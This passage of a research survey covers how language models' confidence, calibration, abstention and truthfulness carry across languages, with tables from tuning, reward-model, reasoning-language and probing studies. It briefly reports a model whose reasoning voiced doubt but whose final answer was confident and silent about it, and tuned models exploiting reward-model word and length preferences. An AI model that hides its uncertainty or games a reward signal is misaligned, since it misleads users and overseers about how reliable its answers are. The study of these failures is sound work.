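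This increase in confidence carries over to languages that the tuning data doesn't contain, but knowledge of the answers does not. After tuning, the models' accuracy in Yoruba, which was absent from the data, stayed the same while their confidence rose, so their calibration got worse.

Gemma 2 tuned on OpenHermes is the extreme case. Before tuning, its average confidence over the 42 languages was at most 37.7%, its accuracy plus its calibration error. If the tuned model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 69%. Confidence would then have risen by roughly 30 points, while accuracy rose by less than 5. The entropy of its answers, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, fell from 1.79 to 0.95 bits. With four options, entropy is 2 bits when all four are equally likely and 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two.

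The effect was much smaller in the two larger models, whose error rose by 1 to 5 points. On MMLU-ProX, Mistral's error fell from 15.0 points to about 13. Calibration on GlobalMMLU also got worse in the high-resource languages, so the models learned overconfidence from the tuning data and it transferred across languages, rather than good English calibration failing to reach Yoruba.

Huang and colleagues tested label smoothing as a remedy. Normally the training target is a probability of 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Label smoothing mixes this target with an even spread over all K tokens:

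target = (1 − β) × original target + β / K

With β = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target probability for the right token at about 0.9, so training doesn't reward the model for going higher. Smoothing lowered the calibration error for every model and dataset on both exams, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Too much smoothing can reduce accuracy, but the method needed no examples in low-resource languages.

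A model can have low calibration error, though, even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. These results rely on calibration error and entropy, so they can't show whether confidence in Yoruba still makes that distinction after smoothing.

### Calibration learned from English questions

Supervised tuning can also improve calibration if the model trains on the same kind of question it will later face. Suppose option A is right in 70% of questions that look alike to the model. If the model gives A a probability of p, its expected loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.7. A model that trains on enough such questions should therefore learn to be 70% confident in A. Whether it stays calibrated in another language is a separate question.

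*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) found that calibration largely did not carry over from English to other languages. The team fine-tuned five multilingual models on SQuAD, a set of about 88,000 English questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. They then tested the models on 1,190 questions of the same type in 12 languages. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the study in 2026 as *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*.

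| Average of five models | Script | Exactly right (%) | ECE (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Latin | 67.5 | 7.3 |
| Spanish | Latin | 51.1 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 53.1 | 14.0 |
| Turkish | Latin | 39.7 | 19.2 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 42.2 | 19.7 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 44.2 | 20.2 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 37.1 | 21.2 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 38.2 | 21.3 |

Calibration error was nearly three times as high in Arabic and Hindi as in English. Script does not explain the pattern, because Chinese did as well as Spanish, and Vietnamese and Turkish did almost as badly as Arabic. Depending on the model, calibration error had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.77 with a language's grammatical distance from English and −0.31 to −0.72 with its share of the pretraining data. These two factors are probably related, and 12 languages are too few to separate their effects.

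The passage contains the answer, so the errors can't come from not knowing the fact. The models either misread the Arabic or Hindi text or marked an answer that was slightly too long or too short, which also counts as wrong. In both cases their confidence didn't fall enough.

Some of the calibration error came from changing datasets rather than languages. The team also tested XLM-R, one of the five models, on TyDiQA, a dataset with questions written directly in nine languages. When XLM-R was trained on TyDiQA's own English questions, its calibration error in English was 7.3 points. When it was trained on SQuAD, which is also in English, the error was 14.1, close to its nine-language average of 14.8. Switching to a different English dataset therefore hurt its calibration about as much as changing languages had in the first test. Researchers who train a model on an English dataset and test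 it on a different dataset in Hindi would be wrong to attribute all of this loss to Hindi.

Translated training examples helped one model much more than the other. The team compared training sets of about 59,600 examples each. One was entirely in English, and another had about 9,900 English examples plus their translations into Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese. For mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, the average error was 12.2 points with the English set and 5.6 with the translated one. For mT5, a later Google model, the error was only slightly lower with the translated set, at 22.4 points compared with 23.3. In English, however, mBERT did worse with the translated set, with an error of 10.9 points compared with 3.7.

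Even a much smaller addition, 1,000 examples in five other languages alongside almost 100 times as much English data, cut mBERT's average error from 16.4 points to 5.9. Temperature scaling, which requires no retraining, cut the error to 6.3 when the temperature was fitted on English questions and to 5.9 when it was fitted on seven languages.

These models date from 2018 to 2023, and only Llama 2 resembles a current assistant. Larger models may not solve the problem, since the larger version of XLM-R had an error of 21.6 points on the 12-language test, compared with 12.4 for the smaller version. The training runs by Du and colleagues, on models of 27 to 31 billion parameters, are more encouraging because English-only tuning narrowed Qwen3.8's gap in overconfidence.

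Du and colleagues typically trained on 24,000 decision questions. They found that tuning corrected calibration more readily than accuracy, and that training on English examples also improved results in Tamil. Adding examples in the target language helped mainly where the losses were large, and the benefit shrank after about 2,000 examples. No amount of data they tried closed the accuracy gap.

Their comparison of 25 published models also suggests that fine-tuning matters more for confidence than for knowledge. Differences between models built on the same base accounted for 3% of the variation in how much accuracy models lost across languages, but 22% of the variation in how much overconfidence they gained. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can therefore have similar accuracy in Hindi but noticeably different calibration.

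### English preferences as a guide for other languages

Preference tuning transfers more easily, at least for general answer quality. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They used the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 as base models. They tested the reward models on a translated version of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

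The English-trained reward models beat the ones trained in the test language in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. In Korean, the Llama version picked the better answer 71.6% of the time after English training and 67.3% after Korean training. However, the models trained in the test language learned from translated preferences, and fresh judgments by Korean speakers might have produced a better Korean reward model.

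The average also depends heavily on the reasoning category, which includes programming and math. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 79.3% on reasoning, while the Chinese-trained one scored 52.6%. Machine translation may have damaged the code and formulas in the translated training data. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the English-trained model scored 54.7%, close to chance, and the Chinese-trained one scored 68.7%. Without the reasoning category, English training is worse than Chinese training for both base models, though it remains better in Korean, Spanish and Italian.

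Transfer is incomplete even where English is the best training language available. ArmoRM, a published reward model that Hong and colleagues also tested, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish, 71.5% in Korean and 69.6% in Chinese. The lower scores in the two non-Latin scripts could be due to the script, the amount of training text or the quality of the translated test.

Wu and colleagues used a reward model trained in one language to tune a model in another. Their summarization experiments covered English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, of which only Russian uses a non-Latin script. They either used reinforcement learning or had the model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Human judges preferred the results to those of the untuned model in up to 70% of cases or slightly more.

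With the second method, using a reward model from a different language gave an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 language pairs, as judged by a larger language model, where 50% would mean no improvement. Training a reward model on translated data gave 57.5%.

A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for certain words, which a model writing in the reward model's language can exploit but a model writing in another language mostly cannot. As weak support, they found that word counts alone predicted a reward model's scores slightly better in its own language (R² of 0.65 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect prediction).

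If this is right, it has a drawback for honesty, because rewards tied to English wording may fail to transfer for useful hedges as well as for accidental quirks. An English reward model that had learned to give higher scores to doubtful answers containing "I think" would probably not do the same for *shāyad* ("perhaps") in Hindi.

Yang, Wu and colleagues derived their reward from a chat model. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had tuned on English preferences. For each of 3,000 prompts, the model wrote ten answers in each language. The team then scored every answer by how much more probable it was under the tuned model than under the same model before preference tuning. For scoring, they replaced the original prompt with its English equivalent plus an instruction to answer in the relevant language. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a new preference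 pair, then repeated the process once.

English preference tuning alone raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in Russian from 3.3% to 13.8%, and two rounds of the new method then raised it to 25.8%. In a separate run with lower-resource languages, two rounds raised the win rate from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

Some of this improvement comes from the judge's preference for longer answers. Over the five main languages, the average answer grew from about 1,700 to 2,250 characters during the two rounds. The average win rate rose by 12.7 points, but only 6.0 after correcting for length. Longer answers leave more room for invented facts, and a judge that compares overall quality may miss them.

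None of these three studies set out to measure honesty. Hong and colleagues' categories are chat, safety and reasoning, and Wu and colleagues' judges compared summaries and conversations. When Yang, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o check their reward, the criteria were that an answer be in the right language, address the request, and be comprehensible and fluent. A well-written answer that confidently states an error could meet most of these criteria.

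### Truthfulness

In one relevant check, Yang, Wu and colleagues used translated versions of TruthfulQA to measure how often a model assigns the best true answer a higher probability than every false one.

| Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA (%) | English | Russian | Spanish | German | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised tuning | 30.6 | 29.2 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| After English preference tuning | 38.6 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
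| After two rounds in five languages | 39.0 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 34.3 |

Preference tuning in English raised the score by 8.0 points in English and by about 5 points, roughly two thirds as much, in the other four languages, including Russian. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the later multilingual rounds made no detectable difference. The gain in Russian is fairly direct evidence that English training can make a model favor true statements in another script. It does not establish that the model writes more true statements, because Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores of this general kind agree poorly with human ratings of written answers.

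Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, tested written answers in nine languages, including Arabic and Thai. GPT-4 translated TruthfulQA, three native speakers checked each translation, and the team corrected the errors. A fine-tuned judge model then labeled whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Its truthfulness labels matched human labels on 94% of English answers, 91% of Arabic answers and 87% of Thai answers.

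Liu and colleagues tuned three base models mainly to translate English text, much of it factual passages from Wikipedia, into other languages. They hoped this would bring the models' internal representations of other languages closer to those of English, so that knowledge learned in English could be used in other languages. The training included no examples meant to teach honesty.

To choose the training languages, they gave the model the same sentences in all nine languages and measured the distances between the resulting internal states. They sorted the languages into three groups by these distances. From each group, they picked the language that brought all the languages closest to English overall when the model was tuned on it. For Google's Gemma 7B, they chose German, Chinese and Arabic.

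Tuning Gemma on these three languages raised the average share of its answers that were both truthful and informative from 22.2% to 31.9%. Tuning on all eight languages besides English raised it only to 26.3%. In Arabic, the score was 25.2% with three training languages and 19.3% with eight, slightly below the untuned model's 19.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that languages interfere with one another during training. Scores fell unevenly as languages were added, with five doing better than four, so the best number may differ for another model.

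The combined score hides a change in how often the model answered at all. Liu and colleagues also report the share of truthful answers separately, so Gemma's answers can be divided into three groups.

| Gemma 7B, before → after tuning (%) | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | Not truthful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of nine languages | 22.2 → 31.9 | 56.7 → 43.9 | 21.1 → 24.2 |
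| German | 19.7 → 45.9 | 65.9 → 38.8 | 14.4 → 15.3 |
| Arabic | 19.7 → 25.2 | 58.0 → 54.0 | 22.3 → 20.8 |
| Thai | 15.8 → 19.7 | 61.1 → 49.0 | 23.1 → 31.3 |

On average, the model gave fewer empty answers, more useful true ones and slightly more false ones. In German, nearly all the additional informative answers were true. In Thai, false answers rose by 8 points and useful true answers by only 4, so the net score fell even though the study's main measure rose. In Arabic, useful true answers rose and false answers fell, although the fall in false answers was too small to rule out chance.

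A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance could therefore misread this result. Some of the uninformative answers may have been sensible abstentions, and training a model to stop abstaining in a language it knows poorly makes it less honest in that language.

### Abstention, and an experiment nobody seems to have run

To test transfer directly, researchers would train a model on English examples to say "I don't know" and then measure how often it says this in another script. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment for Arabic, Hebrew or Hindi.

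The closest work is *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024). It tested existing abstention methods in 15 languages, including Nepali and Marathi, which are written in Devanagari. It measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model rightly answers or rightly abstains. With Aya 13B on exam questions, a method based on instruction tuning scored 53.9% in high-resource languages and 40.4% in low-resource ones. A method that asks the model for its confidence scored 61.3% and 48.6%. In low-resource languages, the model stated the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

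That repeated number is clear evidence of failed self-assessment. The drop in abstain accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy. If such a model answers fewer questions correctly in Nepali, its abstain accuracy falls even though its tendency to abstain hasn't changed.

A habit of abstaining learned in English may be fragile in a language such as Hebrew, because it can fail after a much smaller change, the removal of one English sentence from the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Half of its training prompts told it to do so, and the other half did not. When tested without that instruction, the model no longer declined any unanswerable question.

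*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that when reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning in one language, much of the improvement transferred to others. But a math problem has the same answer in every language, while whether a model should abstain depends on what it can recall in the language of the question. For example, it may need to answer a question in English but decline the same question in Hindi.

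The missing experiment could use R-tuning, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes. Like Meta's procedure for Llama 3, R-tuning finds the questions a model answers wrongly and trains the model to decline them. To test transfer, researchers would do both steps in English only.

Before training, researchers would also ask every test question several times in English and in Hindi and record which ones the model can answer in each language. The most informative questions are those it can answer in only one language, because its behavior on them after training would depend on what kind of learning took place.

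| What the model can answer | In Hindi, if it learned to check what it can recall | In Hindi, if it learned which topics to decline | In Hindi, if it learned to abstain only in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In English but not in Hindi | Abstains | Invents an answer | Invents an answer |
| In Hindi but not in English | Answers | Abstains | Answers |
| In neither language | Abstains | Abstains | Invents an answer |

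Questions of the first kind should be common. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model in Persian, which uses Arabic script, on facts about subjects that its training had covered in English but not in Persian. The transfer score was 39.9%, so the model could not retrieve most of the facts it had learned in English. Researchers who skipped the initial check in each language would mistake these missing facts for failures to abstain.

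Two control models would make the result easier to interpret. Researchers would train one on the same number of English questions without abstentions, to show how often the model already declines to answer in Hindi. They would train the other on abstentions in both English and Hindi, to show how much improvement is possible. Including Turkish and Russian would help separate the effect of script from the effects of grammar and the amount of text. Researchers would also need to repeat the recall check after training, since fine-tuning can change what a model can retrieve.

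The scoring has to count unnecessary abstentions as well as missed ones, because a model that declined every Hindi question would catch all the unanswerable ones but be useless. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared training methods on answerable and unanswerable English questions. The method that caught the most unanswerable questions also had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of its refusals were for answerable questions.

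Researchers would need nearly 400 questions per language for each row of the table to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in abstention, such as 50% in English and 40% in Hindi. They should also record token probabilities to distinguish a model with poorly calibrated confidence in Hindi from one that only fails to produce "I don't know" (*mujhe nahīṁ patā*).

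## Reasoning and checking in a different language from the question

A model that receives a question in Hindi can reason about it in English, or check its Hindi answer in English. The question and the model's stored facts stay the same, so researchers can see how the working language affects the result. Suppose the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly when it reasons in Hindi, but well when it reasons in English. Missing facts alone would not explain the difference, which would seem to come partly from how the model assesses its answers in Hindi.

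This inference has a gap because reasoning in English can also change the answers. Goldman and colleagues found that a model sometimes stores a fact in one language but fails to retrieve it in another. In the invented case below, a model answers 100 Hindi questions, and its confidence on each question is the same whichever language it reasons in.

| Questions | Confidence | Answer after reasoning in Hindi | Answer after reasoning in English |
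| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 facts it can recall in both languages | 90% | Right | Right |
| 20 facts it can recall only in English | 90% | Wrong | Right |
| 30 facts it cannot recall | 50% | Wrong | Wrong |

AUROC rises from 0.8 to 1.0 with English reasoning, although no confidence value changes. The whole gain comes from better recall. To rule out recall as the cause of a gain, researchers can keep the answer fixed and change only the language of the check, or compare only questions that the model answers correctly in both languages.

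### Reasoning in English across 22 languages

Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, ran the broadest experiment on reasoning language. They gave models of several sizes multiple-choice questions from two human-curated datasets in 22 high-, mid- and low-resource languages, and had them reason at length before answering. They compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty. Some used token probabilities, and others, such as stated confidence, used only the model's text. They scored the results without a judge model, which avoids the problem that judges work less well outside English.

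When the questions were in low-resource languages, reasoning in English substantially improved the uncertainty estimates and closed the gap with high-resource languages. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but have trouble generating text in them. Token probabilities worked best for smaller models and stated confidence for larger ones, which fits the difference Xue and colleagues saw between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5.

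Other results cast doubt on whether models, at least small ones, fully understand questions in other languages. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on math problems in 19 low-resource languages. Translating the problem into English helped most. Giving the model an English outline of the reasoning raised accuracy by only about 2 points on average and helped in 13 of the 19 languages. When the problem was left in its original language, the outline raised accuracy by 10.5 points in Uyghur, which uses Arabic script, and lowered it by 5.7 points in Maltese, which uses Latin script.

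The concern that reasoning in English changes the answers is also justified. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that English reasoning gave equal or better accuracy on both tests where it was compared with reasoning in the question's language, with larger gains in low-resource languages. Better uncertainty estimates therefore tend to come with better answers. *PluraMath* (2026) adds that some of the gain may come from the instruction to reason step by step, which its English-reasoning prompt included, rather than from the change of language.

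A better estimate helps the user only if the model reports it. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that misread a question in Swahili. In its reasoning, the model expressed doubt about the wording and considered other interpretations, but its final answer was confident and did not mention the doubt. Moving the reasoning to English would not by itself correct this failure to express uncertainty.

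The gap may be smaller in the strongest models. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked frontier models for their confidence before and after reasoning, and found that translating the tasks into an underrepresented language mostly had no statistically significant effect on calibration error. The models were more confident in fabricated answers than in any other kind of error, and reasoning lowered that confidence only from 0.84 to 0.76.

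### One answer judged in six languages

When a model judges its own answer, the question, the answer, and the instruction asking whether the answer is right can each be in a different language. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied all three independently in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered every question in 36 combinations of question and answer language, then judged each answer under instructions in all six languages. They measured confidence as P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right.

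Whether the question language or the answer language mattered more depended on the type of question. For accuracy on exam questions, the question language mattered more. The models scored 19.8 points higher on questions in English than in Hindi, while changing the requested answer language changed scores by at most 2.6 points. On trivia, both languages had large effects. On questions about particular cultures, the answer language mattered more.

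Changing the language of the judging instruction is the cleanest test of self-assessment, because the answers being judged stay the same. Averaged over all combinations, this changed AUROC by at most 0.02 and calibration error by up to 4 points, which is small next to the overall calibration error of between 27 and 37 points on the three tests. French instructions, not English ones, gave the lowest error on all three. Some individual cases varied far more than the averages. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 under English or French instructions and less than 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones.

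So asking for the judgment in English does little to help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But this test is narrower than the one by Alfarano and colleagues. The models did not reason before judging, the question and answer stayed in their own languages, and the words "True" and "False" were always in English.

On trivia and cultural questions, AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.03 higher when the requested answer was in the same language as the question or the judging instruction, but calibration did not improve. Calibration on trivia was worst when the question was not in English but the requested answer was, with an error of 30.3 points, compared with at most 28.8 for the other combinations. This contrasts with the result for English reasoning, though the difference is small and the answers were short.

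Models also often fail to use the language they are told to use. Human reviewers found that only 61% of a sample of answers were in the requested language, and for requests in English the share was 34%. Researchers testing English reasoning therefore have to check that the model reasoned in English.

The reviewers also found defects in the exam questions, which come from MMMLU, the test behind many of Zhou and colleagues' figures. Of 24 questions checked per language, 2 had major defects in English and as many as 10 did in Chinese and Hindi. Some translations had turned fractions into dates. The 19.8-point gap between English and Hindi is therefore an upper bound. An automatic judge would have understated the gap, at 3.8 points, because it accepted many wrong answers.

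### Translating the question as well

Developers can also translate the whole request into English before passing it to the model. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, using commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Like the decision models that Du and colleagues studied, these models return a probability for each option. They had to identify what a user wanted from a voice assistant, such as the time or some music. A request could be handled without a person if the probability reached 90%.

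OpenAI's model correctly classified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but it gave the correct label probabilities of 98%, 52% and 30%, respectively. Only the English request would have passed the threshold for an automatic answer. Yao and colleagues compared 1,000 requests in 51 languages, counting only those that a model classified correctly in both English and the other language. The English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Missing facts cannot explain the gap, because the task requires almost no factual knowledge and the counted answers were correct in both languages.

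Script does not explain it well either. In a smaller sample of 150 requests per language, OpenAI's model passed the threshold on 60% of English requests, 54% of Hindi ones and 44% of Arabic ones. The figures for Swahili and Javanese, both in Latin script, were 29% and 24%.

These models were too hesitant about correct answers, whereas Du and colleagues found too much confidence outside English. The two results are compatible, because confidence can fall on correct answers without falling enough on wrong ones. It then separates the two less well, and a system that relies on it can reject good answers while still accepting too many bad ones.

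Using another model to translate the requests into English reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. The requests were originally written in English, and the translation exactly restored the original wording in 18% of cases. The reduction remained after Yao and colleagues removed those cases.

Lower confidence may be appropriate in a language where a model makes more mistakes. Yao and colleagues therefore also gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Before translation, the share of requests the models could accept was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Translation narrowed this gap to between 7 and 14 points, although for OpenAI's model the change could be due to chance. Accuracy also rose, so better self-assessment can explain only part of the improvement.

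Translating harder questions into English can make a model's answers more accurate but its confidence less reliable. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) tested two small models on reading-comprehension and exam questions in their original language and in English translation. The table shows the models' averages for the lowest-resource group, Urdu and Yoruba.

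| Original language → English translation | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, reading comprehension | 46.0 → 85.4 | 9.4 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, exam questions | 28.6 → 35.9 | 12.8 → 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 44.6 → 44.3 | 12.4 → 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 23.5 → 29.4 | 10.0 → 13.1 |

Qwen's 39-point gain on reading comprehension shows that it often failed to understand the original text. Llama did not improve on the same test, which is hard to explain, since Qwen's score suggests that the translations were good. On the exam questions, both models became more accurate but worse calibrated, so they were probably more confident in English than their extra correct answers justified.

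### Feedback in related languages

Feng and colleagues proposed having a model review its answer in several languages before deciding whether to abstain. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes three separate paragraphs of feedback on whether that answer is correct.
3. It reads the question, the answer and the feedback, and judges the answer true or false. If it chooses false, it abstains.

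Feng and colleagues compared four choices of language for the feedback. They selected related languages by averaging six measures of similarity, including grammar, sounds and geography, and taking the three closest. The table gives abstain accuracy averaged over seven low-resource languages; deciding at random whether to abstain would score 50%.

| Language of the feedback | Aya, exam questions (%) | GPT-4, exam questions (%) | Aya, common sense (%) | GPT-4, common sense (%) |
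| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the question | 55.1 | 61.3 | 50.1 | 47.8 |
| English | 59.9 | 61.7 | 52.7 | 42.1 |
| Three random languages | 58.3 | 63.1 | 55.1 | 45.7 |
| Three related languages | 63.5 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 59.2 |

The model reviews its own first answer in every row, so the differences come from the review rather than a better first answer. English feedback beat feedback in the question's own language in three of the four columns, but only Aya's gain on exam questions was larger than 3 points. This supports the idea that self-assessment is weaker in low-resource languages, but suggests that using English helps only to a limited extent.

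The two best-known figures from this study use different units. The gap of "up to 20.5%" between high- and low-resource languages is in percentage points. It matches Aya's scores on common-sense questions, 61.5% in high-resource languages and 41.0% in low-resource ones, with an older method that asks the model whether it needs more information. GPT-4 had larger gaps, up to 32.6 points with a method based on instruction tuning. The gain of "up to 9.2%" from related languages is relative. It corresponds to GPT-4's 5.7-point rise on exam questions, from 62.1% with the best older method to 67.8%.

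Related languages may help more than English because they produce more useful disagreement. The three feedback paragraphs contradicted one another more often when they came from related languages, and decisions to abstain were most accurate when the paragraphs conflicted. Three paragraphs in one language mostly repeated the same points. Feedback quality also matters. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated English feedback the most informative for questions in high-resource languages and the least informative for questions in low-resource ones.

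Culture may also play a part. When Feng and colleagues chose languages from the same cultural group instead of averaging the six similarity measures, abstain accuracy in low-resource languages rose from 44.3% to 53.2%. They argue that feedback in these languages draws on relevant knowledge, which is plausible for local subjects. But the largest gaps between high- and low-resource languages were in subjects such as US history and US foreign policy, where neighboring languages are unlikely to add much.

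All seven low-resource languages are South Asian and use Indic scripts, so their results do not distinguish the effect of script from that of the amount of training text. The high-resource languages are more informative. With related-language feedback on exam questions, GPT-4 scored 81.8% in Russian and 79.4% in Chinese, not far below its 85.2% in German. It scored only 55.5% in Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, lower than in any of the seven Indic-script languages. In Nepali, one of the two languages in Devanagari, Aya scored higher with English feedback (64.9% against 59.5%), while GPT-4 scored higher with related-language feedback (73.0% against 70.3%).

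### Agreement between languages

A model can answer the same question in several languages and abstain if the answers differ. In *MKA*, Duwal (2025) translated each question into about six other languages, had the model answer in each, and translated the answers back. The method picks the answer most similar to the rest. Its confidence depends on how closely the other answers match, and the model abstains if confidence is below a threshold.

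Duwal reports improvements of 71.2% in Bengali and 15.5% in English. Both are relative gains over the best accuracy that any of the models reached without the method, which was 24.5% in Bengali and 62% in English. The new scores, 42.0% and 71.6%, use a different measure:

effective accuracy = (right answers + justified abstentions) / all questions × share of questions answered

Under this formula, a weak model scores higher if it abstains, even at random. A model with 24.5% accuracy that skipped a random quarter of the questions would score 27.9%. The Bengali result is well above that, but its baseline is no better than guessing among four options, and it compares two different models. The English gain can't come from random abstention, because that would lower the score of a model with 62% accuracy. In Yoruba and Japanese, the best scores fell by 24.6% and 11.6%. Duwal attributes the Yoruba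 result to poor translation. Each result is based on only 200 questions.

Agreement between answers in two languages is good evidence only if the model makes different mistakes in each language. Suppose it answers 60% of four-option questions correctly in both Hindi and Bengali. If its errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both answers are right 36% of the time and wrong in the same way about 5% of the time. When the answers agree, they are therefore right 87% of the time. If the model makes the same errors in both languages, the answers always agree but are right only 60% of the time.

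When one model answers in several languages, its answers are likely to share errors. It may have learned the same misconception from texts in many languages, or learned it in English and carried it over. If confidence signals are also shared across languages, as *Shared Doubt* (2026) proposes, the model may be just as confident in an error in Bengali as in Hindi. Feng and colleagues found that decisions to abstain overlapped much more among three related languages than among three unrelated ones, so the most closely related languages may provide the least independent checks.

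Using a second model to check answers can make the check more independent. When Aya wrote the feedback on GPT-4's answers, abstain accuracy on exam questions in the low-resource languages rose from 67.8% to 71.5%, even though Aya is a much weaker model. In high-resource languages, Aya's feedback generally made decisions about when to abstain worse.

### Local knowledge and cost

A model that works through English can fail to use knowledge it holds in the user's language. On Yeom and colleagues' questions about culture, models answered 60.8% correctly when both question and answer were in that culture's language, and about 49% when neither was. For questions about Hindi-speaking culture, using Hindi for both added 19 points after adjusting for the models' general ability in each language. Xue and colleagues found that prompting in the matching language also made models' confidence more reliable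 on such questions. Even where models reason better in English overall, *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that translating the question sometimes introduces errors they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language.

The more elaborate methods also take a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues' method calls the model five times per question: once to answer, three times for feedback and once to decide. With six languages, MKA needs six answers and a dozen translations. Mitra and Agrawal reduce the computation by having the model answer in the question's language first, then adding an English translation to the prompt only when the first result looks unreliable.

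## Signals of knowing and not knowing inside the model

Feedback and stated confidence depend on text the model writes. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for signs of doubt there and test whether the same signs appear in every language.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers choose a layer and a token and record h, the list of several thousand numbers that the layer produces for that token. They do this for thousands of questions and label each question by whether the model's answer was right. They then fit one weight per number, plus a constant b, so that this formula predicts the labels as well as possible:

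P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

The term w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction, and the further h lies along it, the higher the predicted probability. The model itself does not change.

To test transfer, researchers record h while the model answers in Hindi and apply the English probe's weights unchanged. They also need a second probe trained on Hindi answers. If only the Hindi probe works, the signal exists in Hindi but lies in a different direction. If neither works, the signal is missing at that point in the model, or a linear classifier cannot detect it.

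### An English probe in five other languages

*Shared Doubt* reports this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models wrote short answers to trivia questions and exam questions without answer options. GPT-4.1 marked the answers and agreed with native speakers on 90% of a sample, though less often in Japanese. The probe takes a weighted average of all layers and learns the layer weights along with its other parameters.

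The study's main probe was trained on French answers. The table gives AUROC first for the version trained on English, then for a probe trained in the test language. Both probes read the last token of the answer.

| English probe / own-language probe | Script | Llama 3.1, trivia | Qwen3, trivia | Llama 3.1, exam | Qwen3, exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Latin | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
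| French | Latin | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Spanish | Latin | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Polish | Latin | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.79 |

The English probe stays well above chance in every language. On average it scores about 0.03 below the own-language probe in French and 0.08 below it in Japanese. The average gap is similar in Polish (0.06) and Russian (0.07), which are related languages in different scripts, so Cyrillic seems to make little difference.

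The own-language probes work as well in Russian and Japanese as in English, even though the models answer far fewer questions correctly in those languages. Llama answered 38% of the trivia questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese, but the Japanese probe could still separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity.

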